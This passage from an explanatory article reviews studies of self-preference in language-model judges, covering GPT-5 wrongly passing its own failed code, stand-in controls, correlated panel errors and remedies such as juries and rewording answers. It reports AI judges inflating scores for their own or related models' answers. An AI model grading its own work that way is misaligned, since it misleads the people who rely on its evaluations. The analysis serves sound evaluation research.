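β measures how closely the judge follows the human raters, γ is its self-bias, and λ is its bias towards other models in its family. Another term adjusts for which quality is being rated. Suppose β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. If the human raters give two answers 0.5 each, the judge gives an unrelated model's answer 0.40 and its own 0.65.

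GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both had positive self-bias. The older Claude models had almost none, and Llama 3 8B rated its own answers too low, mainly on faithfulness to the source text. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) isolates this family preference because its judges never score their own output.

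The self-biases were small, but so were the differences between models. Most average scores were between 0.90 and 1.0, and the gap of 0.02 between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as large as the bias. A benchmark that used either model as its only judge could therefore rank the two in the wrong order.

The method depends on human scores that capture quality well. Suppose GPT-4o's answers are better than most, but the raters give nearly everything high marks. If GPT-4o correctly scores its own answers higher, the regression counts the extra points as self-bias. Similarly, a weak model that correctly gives its own answers low scores appears biased against itself. The results partly fit this pattern, since two of the strongest models had positive bias and one of the weakest had negative bias.

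The raters' scores were noisy, with an average agreement of 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate their estimates. They got similar results when they replaced the human scores with ratings by models from another family, so rater noise is less likely to explain all of the bias. Controlling for answer length also changed little. The regression still assumes that people and judges otherwise have the same preferences, so a judge that rates a style more highly than people do, and writes in that style, will appear self-biased.

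### Lists of criteria

Pombal and colleagues tested whether self-preference persists in twelve judges when each rubric criterion is a matter of fact. IFEval contains 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas". For LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the judges had to say whether a piece of code would pass each of 5,685 tests.

One measure of self-preference divides a judge's rate of false passes on its own answers by its rate on unrelated models' answers. This extends HSPP to account for judges that are lenient with everyone. The comparison excludes other models from the judge's family because, if the judge favors them too, including them would make its self-preference look smaller.

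On IFEval, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only those of Gemma 3 27B (1.08) and Qwen3 235B (1.30) were clearly so. These ratios had little room to rise. Gemma's could not have exceeded 1.14, because it wrongly passed 88% of the criteria that unrelated models had failed. Strong models had few failures of their own to judge. GPT-5 failed 32 criteria and wrongly passed seven of them, so its ratio of 1.47 had a wide 95% confidence interval, from 0.48 to 2.53.

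The researchers also had the nine open-weight judges compare IFEval answers in pairs. Self-preference was considerably stronger in this format than with rubrics or direct scores. The researchers suggest that a judge may recognise its own answer more easily when another model's answer is beside it.

### GPT-5's ratio of 20

The ratios on LiveCodeBench varied much more. The last column of this table, calculated from the published counts, shows how many more passes per 100 tests a judge awarded its own code than it would have if it had treated its own failures like those of unrelated models.

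| Judge | False passes, own code | False passes, unrelated models | Ratio | Judging accuracy | Extra passes per 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 | 97% | 2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 | 91% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 | 95% | 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 | 79% | 7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 | 65% | 0 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate of the twelve judges and also had by far the highest ratio. Accuracy covers about 70,000 verdicts on all twelve models' code. Only 337 of these, about 0.5%, were on tests that GPT-5's own code failed. GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of the 337, but even misjudging all of them would have lowered its accuracy by no more than half a point.

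The ratio is so high mainly because GPT-5 made very few such mistakes on other models' code. Llama 4 Maverick passed its own failed code twice as often as GPT-5 passed its own, but its ratio is only 1.3 because it also passed most of the other models' failed code. It inflated its own score by about seven points, compared with two for GPT-5. A ratio of 20 is therefore strong evidence that GPT-5 treats its own failed code differently, but a poor measure of how much this distorts a benchmark.

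GPT-5's failures might be harder to detect, because a strong programmer's mistakes are often subtler than a weak one's. To test this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately all twelve judges had assessed them. On programs where the judges were 50% to 70% accurate, GPT-5's ratio was still about 14, and it was 8.9 in a small group of even harder ones. GPT-oss-120B's ratio followed no clear pattern. It was 1.1 in one hard group and 8.4 in a smaller, harder one, so the test doesn't show how much of its apparent self-preference comes from difficulty.

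Another comparison paired GPT-5 with one strong model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. GPT-5 was 5.5 times as likely to mark its own failure as a pass as it was Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and 12.3 times as likely as it was Qwen3 235B's. Differences between the tests can't explain this gap, but two programs can fail the same test for different reasons. If GPT-5 misread a problem when it wrote the code, it may misread it the same way when it judges the code.

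GPT-oss-120B's verdicts on code by GPT-5, another OpenAI model, support an explanation of this kind. Its ratio was 6.0 for its own failed code and 9.0 for GPT-5's. A judge that favoured code because it recognised its own work should not favour another model's code even more. Subtle bugs, or mistakes that the two models share, would account for both figures.

### Medical answers and benchmark scores

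HealthBench, the test of medical chat assistants, includes criteria that call for an opinion, such as whether a reply has the right tone. Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five judges from different model families as the reference. They subtracted the panel's score for each model from an individual judge's score for it, then corrected for that judge's general leniency.

Gemma 3 4B raised its own score by 10.9 points out of 100, and GPT-5 raised its own by 4.6. Of the other ten judges, five gave themselves between 0.2 and 2.6 points too many, and five gave themselves up to 2.1 points too few. The researchers describe a clear pattern of judges favouring themselves, but these ten results are mixed.

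Gemma's 10.9 points also reflect more than self-preference. It overrated its larger relatives, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, by 8.5 and 5.8 points and underrated GPT-5 by 12.5. The panel ranked Gemma 3 4B near the bottom and GPT-5 at the top, so Gemma may have misjudged partly because it is too weak a model to tell good medical answers from poor ones. GPT-5's 4.6 points did not change the ranking, because the panel already put it eight points ahead of the next model. A bonus of that size could change the order in the middle of the table, where several models were within two points of one another.

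Self-preference varied with the type of criterion. It was slightly higher on HealthBench's negative criteria, which describe a fault and deduct points if it is present. The odds that a judge would unduly favour its own answer roughly doubled on criteria in cases about emergency referrals and global health. The estimate for cases about communication was higher, at 6.5 times the odds, but the data are compatible with anything from 1.1 to 38.

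### When the panel makes the same mistakes

An answer key or a program's test gives a verdict that doesn't depend on any model's opinion. When a panel of models gives the verdict instead, its members may share the bias that the researchers want to measure. On HealthBench, the panel included GPT-oss-120B, whose ratio with the full panel as reference was 1.00, which suggests no self-preference. When the researchers removed it from the panel, its ratio rose to 1.26. The ratio for GPT-5, a related model that was not on the panel, also rose, from 1.54 to 1.67.

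Removing relatives doesn't make the remaining judges independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the reference verdict was the majority opinion of 100 people. He then calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

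effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than its best member (71.8%). Nine judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have been right about 94% of the time. Even on the pairs where all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. If the errors of the three judges behind the DBG score were equally correlated, those judges would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent judges.

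People often disagree about such sentences, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings that the models share. Pombal and colleagues also found shared errors on objective criteria. They looked at the LiveCodeBench tests that every model's code had failed, where the only correct verdict is a fail. Five judges from different families still tended to wrongly pass the same ones, with agreement 0.15 above chance on a scale up to 1.

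Shared errors can distort a self-preference score in either direction. If the panel makes the same mistake as the judge, it counts an undeserved self-vote as deserved, and the score is too low. If the panel's members share a preference that the judge lacks, they may mark down the judge's good answers, which makes deserved self-votes look undeserved and the score too high.

### A judge that could not answer the question

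Even with a perfect answer key, HSPP may partly reflect guessing rather than self-preference. It counts only questions that the judge got wrong, which are the ones where the judge is least able to recognise a right answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* compares such a judge to a student who couldn't answer an exam question in writing and now has to answer it as multiple choice. The student may guess or rely on superficial clues, and will sometimes pick their earlier answer as a result.

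The judge may also repeat its own error when it grades, which can look like self-preference. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges graded other models' answers against their own answers. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. In some cases, the overestimate was especially large for models from the same provider.

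The ratio that Pombal and colleagues use partly solves this problem, but the failures it compares may contain different mistakes, even on the same test. A more direct method compares how often a judge votes for its own "Sydney" with how often it votes for another model's "Sydney" on the same question.

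## Comparing a judge's vote for itself with its vote for another model

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, repeats the experiments of four earlier studies and compares each judge's undeserved votes for itself with its votes for other models' wrong answers.

### Replacing the judge's answer

The researchers start with the questions on which the reference verdict favours a rival's answer over the judge's. The judge first compares its own answer with the rival's. It then compares the rival's answer with one from a third model, a stand-in that also did worse than the rival on that question:

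excess = probability of a vote for its own inferior answer − probability of a vote for the stand-in's inferior answer

Suppose the judge has a 60% probability of preferring its own "Sydney" to the rival's "Canberra", and a 45% probability of preferring another model's "Melbourne" to "Canberra". The excess is 15 percentage points. The judge would have given the other 45 points to a wrong answer anyway. Each probability is an average over both orders of the answers, and if several models qualify as stand-ins, the researchers average over them too.

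A paired t-test then shows whether the average excess could be due to chance:

t = average excess ÷ (standard deviation of the excess ÷ √number of questions)

If the average excess is 15 points, with a standard deviation of 50 over 100 questions, the standard error is 50 ÷ √100, or 5, and t is 15 ÷ 5, or 3. The test is one-sided, for an excess above zero, so a t of about 1.7 is enough at the usual 5% level.

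The researchers match individual answers rather than whole models. A strong model can stand in for a weak judge on any question that both got wrong, even if it does much better overall. The two wrong answers don't have to contain the same mistake.

They applied this control to 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 pairs of answers. The datasets for mathematics, MMLU and code came from *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, and those for general instructions, common misconceptions and translation came from *Beyond the Surface*. Two sets of news summaries came from the 2024 experiments on self-recognition. The ninth dataset, QuALITY, has multiple-choice questions about long passages. Mahbub and Feng had used it in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* to study whether disguising a judge's writing reduces its self-preference.

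The next table shows some of the results. The fourth column is the difference between the two published figures on either side of it.

| Judge | Task | Vote for own inferior answer | Vote for a stand-in's | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | General instructions | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
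| Qwen2.5 32B | General instructions | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | General instructions | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | QuALITY | 33.5% | 41.1% | −7.6 |
| GPT-4 | CNN summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

On general instructions, Qwen2.5 0.5B voted for its own inferior answers more often than any other judge, and Qwen2.5 32B did so least often. Their positions nearly reverse when each judge's votes for its own inferior answers are compared with its votes for other models' inferior answers. The 0.5B model voted for the inferior answer about half the time, as random voting would, whether the answer was its own or another model's. The 32B model rarely voted for other models' inferior answers, but voted for its own about twice as often. A developer who chose the judge with the fewest undeserved votes for itself would therefore have picked one of the more self-preferring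 models.

The control also explains why Qwen2.5 72B's undeserved self-votes on MMLU depended heavily on the rival in the original study. In the re-analysis, the judge voted for its own wrong answer with a probability of 99.6% when Llama 3.2 1B had the right one and 30.9% when GPT-4o did. For stand-ins, the probabilities were 87.4% and 19.2%. The judge's excess was therefore nearly the same against both rivals, at 12.2 and 11.7 percentage points, although it ranged from 9.5 to 33.6 points against the other five. Most of the 99.6% reflects the judge's tendency to vote against the 1B model's right answers even when the wrong answer was not its own.

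### GPT-4's negative result on news summaries

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less often than for inferior summaries by stand-in models. This result removes the original experiments' evidence of self-preference, but it gives weaker support for the claim that the two models are biased against their own work.

GPT-4's stand-ins were Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B, all newer than GPT-4. A stand-in's summary may be only slightly worse than the rival's when GPT-4's is clearly worse, but the matching counts both as losses. A fair judge that sometimes misses small differences would then vote for the stand-in more often than for itself.

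The choice of reference judge could have the same effect. The researchers used GPT-5 to decide which summary was better, after checking its instructions against a small set of human judgments. If GPT-5 favours other OpenAI models, it will rule against GPT-4's summaries only when they are clearly worse, but will also rule against the stand-ins' summaries in close comparisons. The samples are also small, with 59 inferior GPT-4 summaries on CNN articles and 104 on XSUM.

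### What the 89.6% refers to

The re-analysis *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* is best known for the figure of 89.6%, which is described in three ways. The abstract applies it to the findings that remain statistically significant. The lay summary on the conference's page for the paper gives it as the share of reported instances that show no true self-preference. The body of the paper gives it as the average share of measured self-preference that the judges' uncertainty accounts for, which leaves 10.4% as excess.

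The detailed results support the last description. For each judge and task, the researchers subtracted the vote for stand-ins from the original self-vote rate and calculated the percentage removed. For Qwen2.5 72B on MMLU, the subtraction removes 42.7 of 62.0 points, or 69%. The simple average is 89.6% over the 50 results that do not involve news summaries, and would be 93.5% with the four summary results included.

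So for every ten votes that judges gave to their own inferior answers, they gave roughly nine to other models' inferior answers in the same position. Even so, 28 of the 54 results show a statistically significant excess, when chance would produce only two or three. Judges that favoured the stand-ins have percentages above 100, and these offset the lower percentages of judges that clearly favoured themselves. On MMLU, for example, Llama 3.3 70B has the highest excess in the study and a percentage of 64%, but averaging that with Llama 3.2 3B's 167% gives 116%, which would suggest that neither model favours itself.

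The figure also depends on which votes count as self-preference. The researchers count every vote a judge casts for its own answer when that answer is worse, even though a judge choosing at random would vote that way 50% of the time. Few people would call all of those votes self-preference.

### Are the stand-ins comparable?

The control assumes that the judge's answer and the stand-in's are equally bad. The researchers acknowledge that matching by outcome does not guarantee this. Two answers can be wrong for different reasons. On open-ended tasks, an answer can lose narrowly or badly, and the panel that decides this may be biased. Strong judges also give few inferior answers to study, and Qwen2.5 72B's excess of 20.0 points on MATH500 comes from 20 questions.

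One check compared how often each judge's answers beat the rivals' answers with how often its stand-ins' answers beat them. The two rates were close to equal and had a correlation of 0.85, so the stand-ins were not generally much stronger or weaker than the judges. Leaving out stand-ins from the judge's own model family barely changed the results.

The researchers ran two stricter checks on mathematics, MMLU and code. In the first, they kept only stand-ins that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. For example, the judge compares its own "Sydney" with "Canberra", and another model's "Sydney" with the same "Canberra", so the two wrong answers differ only in their explanations. In the second check, they kept only the two stand-ins closest to the judge in overall accuracy. The table gives the average excess in percentage points, ± its standard error.

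| Judge | All stand-ins | Same wrong answer | Two closest in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12.8 ± 1.7 | 7.9 ± 2.5 | 7.9 ± 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 11.6 ± 1.7 | 11.8 ± 2.4 | 3.9 ± 3.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4 ± 1.8 | 13.5 ± 2.3 | 2.1 ± 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 ± 1.9 | −5.4 ± 2.8 | −3.7 ± 4.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −6.8 ± 1.8 | −4.1 ± 2.7 | 3.2 ± 3.8 |

The choice of stand-ins changes the size of each judge's excess but not the broad pattern, although the researchers conclude that it does not affect their findings. When the stand-in gave the same wrong answer, the three judges at the top of the table still favoured their own version, while the other eight judges in the check averaged zero or below. With stand-ins of similar accuracy, only Qwen2.5 72B's excess is more than twice its standard error.

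These figures also don't match the main results, where Gemma 2 27B had a positive excess on all three tests, so no average of the three could be −6.8. It is also unclear what counts as the same wrong answer for code. The checks are therefore a better guide to which judges have an excess than to how large it is.

The same-answer check is the closest test so far of the idea that self-preference is a repeated error. Eight of the eleven judges fit this explanation because they showed no extra favour for their own version. The other three did, perhaps because they recognise their own text, prefer its style, or argue better for a wrong answer than the stand-ins do. If Qwen2.5 72B gives a more persuasive case for Sydney than a smaller model does, judges that wrote neither answer might prefer it too. Having those judges vote on the same pairs would settle whether better arguments explain the preference.

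### How sure the judges were

The researchers also measured how undecided each judge was, using the entropy of its vote, which is 1 when the judge gives each answer a probability of 50% and 0 when it is certain. Judges that were undecided about their own inferior answers also tended to be undecided about the stand-ins' answers, with a correlation of 0.85. The researchers see this as a sign that the votes are unreliable because the questions are hard rather than because the judges favor their own answers.

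However, entropy does not show which answer a judge favours. A judge that votes for its own answer with a probability of 90%, and for the stand-in's with a probability of 10%, has the same entropy of 0.47 in both comparisons, even though it strongly favours itself. The correlation suggests that the difficulty of the question largely determines how certain a verdict is, but it provides little evidence about self-preference, which the difference in votes measures directly.

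### Pairs of equal quality

A different control avoids questions that the judge got wrong. A fair judge has no reason to choose its own answer more often than an equally good one. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models answer 100 prompts from AlpacaEval, the same source of general instructions that the re-analysis used. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored all 2,000 answers from 0 to 10 for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Two answers to a prompt counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25.

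Each model then judged its own answers against others of equal quality. It saw each pair in both orders and had to choose one answer each time. Yang and colleagues counted a vote for itself only if it chose its own answer in both orders. From the share of such pairs, they subtracted a baseline taken from pairs of other models' answers:

bias = share of pairs in which the judge chose its own answer twice − share in which it chose a designated third-party answer twice

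The next table shows the bias for seven of the 20 models. The last column gives the result of a separate test in which each model judged 100 pairs of answers whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points. Yang and colleagues consider a model fit to judge if it picks the better answer in at least 80% of the pairs.

| Judge | Chose its own twice | Baseline | Bias | Correct on clear pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
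| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +0.307 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +0.226 | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +0.152 | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +0.024 | 82% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.001 | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −0.151 | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.229 | 84% |

Eight of the 20 models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly disfavoured them, and three showed no significant bias either way. Seven models failed the test on clear pairs. Among the 13 that passed, six favoured their own answers and five disfavoured them, so poor judging ability does not explain why models disfavoured their own answers. Average answer quality was not clearly related to the bias.

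Yang and colleagues call competent judges that favour themselves "Machiavellian". The name implies that these judges have a strategy, but choices between pairs of answers cannot show whether they do. The paper also reports results by type of task, but its two sets of figures disagree. Qwen3 235B Thinking's bias in text generation is 0.86 in one set and 0.336 in the other.

### How equal the pairs are

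The two scoring models disagreed about the same answer by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the 0.25-point threshold that separates equal answers from unequal ones. Averaging their scores reduces but does not remove this noise. Three human experts sorted 1,000 of the answers, chosen to be hard to tell apart, into groups of equal quality. Their groupings matched the automatic classification for 79.8% of pairs.

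Noisy scores can make a fair judge look biased. Suppose a strong model and a weak one both get an 8.5 for their answers to a prompt. The weak model's score is more likely to be too high, because its answers usually score lower. The strong model's answer is therefore probably better, and a fair judge would choose it more often than not. This would make strong models look biased toward themselves and weak ones biased against themselves. It can't explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose against itself, because its answers scored highly.

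The measured bias changed little when Yang and colleagues loosened their definition of equal scores. When they required identical scores, LongCat's bias was +0.336 and Claude's was −0.214. When they allowed scores to differ by up to 0.75 points, LongCat's bias was +0.266 and Claude's was −0.196.

### A baseline that ignores taste

The more serious problem is the baseline. Yang and colleagues subtract it to remove the judge's general preferences, such as a liking for long answers or a certain style, but the baseline as they define it cannot remove them.

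Take 100 pairs of answers by other models, and suppose the judge picks the same answer in both orders for 80 of them. The definition counts each pair in both directions, so each answer is the designated one once. Each of the 80 pairs therefore adds one success and one failure, while each of the other 20 adds two failures. The baseline is 80 ÷ 200, or 40%. In general:

baseline = share of pairs with a consistent choice ÷ 2

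The baseline does not depend on which answers the judge chooses, so a judge that always prefers the longer answer has the same baseline as an equally consistent judge that always prefers the shorter one. Suppose the first judge also writes longer answers than its rivals and picks its own in 80 of 100 pairs. With a baseline of 0.40, its measured bias is 0.80 − 0.40 = +0.40, although it would have chosen the same answers whoever had written them. If it wrote shorter answers than its rivals, it would seem biased against itself.

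Yang and colleagues used 554 to 948 baseline comparisons for each judge, far fewer than the full definition would produce, so they must have drawn a sample. If they chose the designated answer at random, the baseline would still be half the rate of consistent choices on average. None of the published baselines is above 43.4%, which is consistent with the formula's maximum of 50%.

The baseline does correct for inconsistency. LongCat's baseline was 43.4%, so it made a consistent choice in about 87% of pairs. If it was equally consistent when judging its own answers, it chose them in about 85% of its consistent verdicts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in about 23%. Llama 3.2 3B made a consistent choice in only about 1.4% of pairs, so its self-preference bias of almost zero reflects position bias rather than fairness.

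LongCat's and Claude's biases are therefore real patterns in their choices, but authorship may not be the cause. Claude may write in a style that it rates below other styles. As with the same-answer check, other judges' votes would help identify the cause. If the other 19 models also chose LongCat's answers in about 74% of these pairs, LongCat would just share a common preference.

The stand-in control has a milder form of this weakness. It subtracts the judge's vote for another model's answer, but that answer may lack the length or style the judge likes. A judge that likes long answers and writes them would still show an excess of votes for itself. The researchers accept that their remaining excess might come from such artefacts.

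### Judges with different characters

Developers now train models to have a certain character, which could lead models to share tastes. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models trained to have different characters score the same stories. He was concerned that the best monitor for a model might be one built on the same base model, and that this monitor could also share the model's values and blind spots.

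A judge's character changed the scores it gave to identical stories. But judges only slightly favoured stories by models that shared their character or model family. They were also no better at recognising an author's character when the author came from their own family.

If self-preference arose mainly because judges liked their own character, they should have clearly favoured other authors who shared it. The effect was small, so this explanation is unlikely for stories. Judges could still prefer their own wording, since two models with the same character can write differently.

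### Where an excess remains

The stand-in control leaves clear differences between tasks. The table counts the judges whose excess was significantly above zero.

| Task | Judges tested | Judges with a clear excess | Largest excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 11 | 7 | Llama 3.3 70B, 23.3 |
| Python programs | 11 | 7 | Qwen2.5 72B, 10.3 |
| Competition mathematics | 11 | 2 | Qwen2.5 72B, 20.0 |
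| General instructions | 8 | 5 | Gemma 2 9B, 22.9 |
| Common misconceptions | 3 | 3 | Gemma 2 9B, 12.3 |
| Translation | 3 | 3 | Gemma 2 9B, 8.1 |
| Reading comprehension | 3 | 1 | Llama 4 Scout, 6.5 |
| News summaries | 2 | 0 | None |

MMLU and mathematics questions both have a single right answer, but the size of the excess differs widely between them, so having a single right answer does not prevent an excess. The researchers suggest that judges on MMLU may respond to a persuasive style learned in post-training.

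Larger models tended to have a larger excess. On MMLU, it rose with size across the Qwen2.5 models, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters through 10.3, 12.9 and 17.1 to 19.3 at 72 billion. In the Llama models, it rose from −12.6 for the 3B model to 23.3 for Llama 3.3 70B. Part of this trend may arise because larger judges are more often stronger than their stand-ins. The excess was smaller with stand-ins of similar accuracy, which supports this explanation.

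Some models favour themselves on one task and not on another. Llama 3.3 70B had the largest excess on MMLU, but Yang and colleagues found that it usually chose against itself on general instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also usually chose against itself on those prompts, yet in Pombal and colleagues' study it wrongly passed its own failed code 1.8 times as often as unrelated models' code. The Gemma models were more consistent, favouring their own answers to general instructions under both controls. A judge that passes a test for self-preference on one kind of work may therefore need testing on another.

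Qwen2.5 72B had an excess of 19.3 points on MMLU. Over 100 comparisons, an excess of that size would give a judge about one additional win if it should lose 5 of them. If it should lose 50, it would gain almost ten wins, enough to put it ahead of an equally good rival.

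## Ways of removing self-preference, and how well they work

When a language model acting as a judge favours its own answers, evaluators can replace it, change what they ask it, disguise the answers, make it reason before judging, alter its internal activity, or correct its scores afterwards. Most studies of these remedies report the drop in undeserved votes for the judge's own answers, but that drop alone doesn't show that self-preference has fallen.

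The judge in the earlier example votes for its own wrong answers 60% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 45% of the time, an excess of 15 points. One remedy lowers these rates to 45% and 30%, and another lowers only the rate for its own answers, to 45%. Both reduce the judge's votes for its own wrong answers equally. The first remedy makes the judge more accurate on hard questions but leaves the excess at 15 points, while the second removes the excess.

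### Other judges and panels

The simplest remedy is to use a judge that is neither one of the models being compared nor related to one, so it has no answer of its own to favour. A model related to a candidate is a poor substitute because it can favour that candidate's answers too. In the coding test by Pombal and colleagues, GPT-5 marked failing code by GPT-oss-120B as passing 11.9 times as often as it did failing code by unrelated models. The ratio was 1.6 to 1.7 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged each other.

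When every strong judge is also a candidate, an evaluator can use a panel of judges, as *Replacing Judges with Juries* proposed in 2024. If a panel of five that includes GPT-5 averages its scores, and only GPT-5 favours itself, GPT-5's bonus on HealthBench shrinks from 4.6 points to 0.9. If all five members favour themselves equally, each gets the same small bonus, which puts models outside the panel at a disadvantage.

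Pombal and colleagues tested a panel of five judges from different families that decided by majority vote. For each judge, the table shows the rate at which it wrongly passed its own failed code, divided by the rate for unrelated models' failed code. It also shows the same ratio for the panel's verdicts.

| Panel member | Member's ratio for its own code | Panel's ratio for that code |
|---|---|---|
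| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The ratio fell significantly for every member except Qwen. On IFEval, where the ratios were already low, none of the changes were statistically significant.

Pombal and colleagues conclude that a panel reduces self-preference but doesn't eliminate it. However, GPT-5's remaining ratio of 4.2 may have another cause. The panel passes code only if three members vote for it, so when it passed GPT-5's failed code, at least two judges from other families must have accepted that code too. GPT-5's bugs are probably hard to spot, and the low ratios for Llama and Gemma suggest that theirs are easy. Repeating the vote without GPT-5 would show how much its vote contributes to the ratio.

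The same paper says that accurate members do most to make a panel fair, but its analysis of 2,497 possible panels doesn't support this. It averages the members' individual ratios instead of measuring the panels' verdicts, and panels with more accurate members had higher averages. Accurate members are still worth having because they make fewer mistakes overall.

A panel of five needs about five times as many model calls as a single judge, but it provides less independence than its size suggests. Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to only about two independent ones. Pombal and colleagues also found that dropping the criteria on which judges often disagree reduces self-preference on IFEval. This takes little extra work once a panel has voted, but it probably removes some of the hardest criteria from the test.

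### Preference leakage

A judge and a candidate from different families can still be related through training data. Developers often train a small model on a larger model's answers. If the larger model wrote that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the small one may learn both the mistake and the style of the explanation. When the larger model later judges the small one's answers, they may contain its own error and style.

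According to Pombal and colleagues, Li and colleagues (2025) showed that judges can favour models trained on data that the judges generated. Li and colleagues call this preference leakage. Switching to a different brand of judge therefore does not guarantee neutrality. Pombal and colleagues suspect that most models are related to some degree, because developers train them on one another's output or on similar data. They consider it an open question how to measure this relatedness.

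Leakage could also make the stand-in control underestimate self-preference. If a stand-in learned from the judge's output, the judge may favour the stand-in's answers as well as its own, which shrinks the measured difference between them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* left out stand-ins from the judge's own family in one check, but this does not rule out leakage, because a stand-in from another family may also have learned from the judge's output.

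### Five questions instead of one

Yang and colleagues changed the prompt so that the judge compares two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity before choosing the better one overall. They expected that one familiar feature, such as the judge's own formatting, would be less likely to decide five separate comparisons. Bias fell in all four models for which they report results, by 31.5% on average.

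The baseline and the new prompt appear to use comparable formats, in which the judge sees a pair of answers and replies with one letter. The paper describes the baseline as scoring each answer separately from 0 to 10, which would mean that the researchers changed the format as well as the questions. This description appears to be wrong, because the baseline figures are identical to those from the main experiment, which used the paired format.

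The new prompt does not fully implement the paper's method. The verdict should be a majority vote over the five choices, but the judge may write only its final letter, so there are no five choices to count. A model without a reasoning stage also has nowhere to work through the questions. The prompt also includes a statement that this approach helps reduce cognitive bias, which may itself have influenced the judges.

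LongCat-Flash-Chat accounts for much of the 31.5% overall improvement across the four models. Its bias fell by 69.9%, from 0.307 to about 0.09. The other three improved by about 19% on average if 31.5% is the mean of the four models' percentage reductions, or by about 10% if it is the reduction in their mean bias. Fourteen of the 20 models in the main experiment had a bias large enough to qualify for treatment, including six that were biased against their own answers. The published results cover only the four with the largest bias in favour of their own answers.

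Because the pairs are of roughly equal quality, the results do not depend on questions that the judge got wrong. But the bias score also falls when a judge becomes less consistent:

bias ≈ share of consistent verdicts × (share of those that favour the judge − 0.5)

LongCat originally made the same choice in both orders for about 87% of pairs and chose itself in 85% of those. If the longer prompt had reduced consistent choices to 50% of pairs, and LongCat had still chosen itself in 85% of those, its measured bias would have fallen from 0.31 to 0.18 with no change in its preference. Yang and colleagues report that the judges could still identify the better answer in clearly unequal pairs, but the prompt could still have increased position bias on close pairs, where it is usually strongest. The prompt adds almost no expense, but anyone who tries it should check how often the verdict changes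 with the order.

### Hiding who wrote the answer

Moving an answer into the user's turn lowers stated confidence, but it doesn't help further with self-preference because judges normally see both answers there already. Mahbub and Feng reworded answers instead. Their five judges compared answers to multiple-choice questions about passages of roughly 4,200 words. Each answer included an option and the reasoning behind it. They showed the judges every pair in both orders and discarded verdicts that changed with the order.

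In one study, a separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, replaced two words in each judge's own reasoning with synonyms, avoiding words that appeared in the question. The judges then recognised their own answers less often and voted less often for their own wrong answers. Human raters compared 500 original and altered answers and found them equal in quality.

In their most important check, Mahbub and Feng showed the same pairs of answers, before and after the synonym changes, to judges that had written neither answer. If the synonyms had simply made the answers worse, every judge's preference for them should have fallen. The other judges' preferences moved significantly less than those of the model that had written the answer. The remedy therefore acts on something specific to a model judging its own text, which could not be concluded from a fall in undeserved self-votes alone.

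Replacing words in a judge's own answer may reduce self-preference without making the answer harder to recognise. Language models choose words to which they assign high probability, so a replacement tends to make a text less predictable for the model that wrote it, and to do so more than for other models. A judge that favours predictable text would then rate its altered answer lower, even if it had never recognised the original as its own.

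There may also have been little self-preference to remove. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* used the same questions without altered wording and, after applying its stand-in control, found an excess of only 6.5 points for Llama 4 Scout and none for Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen2.5 7B.

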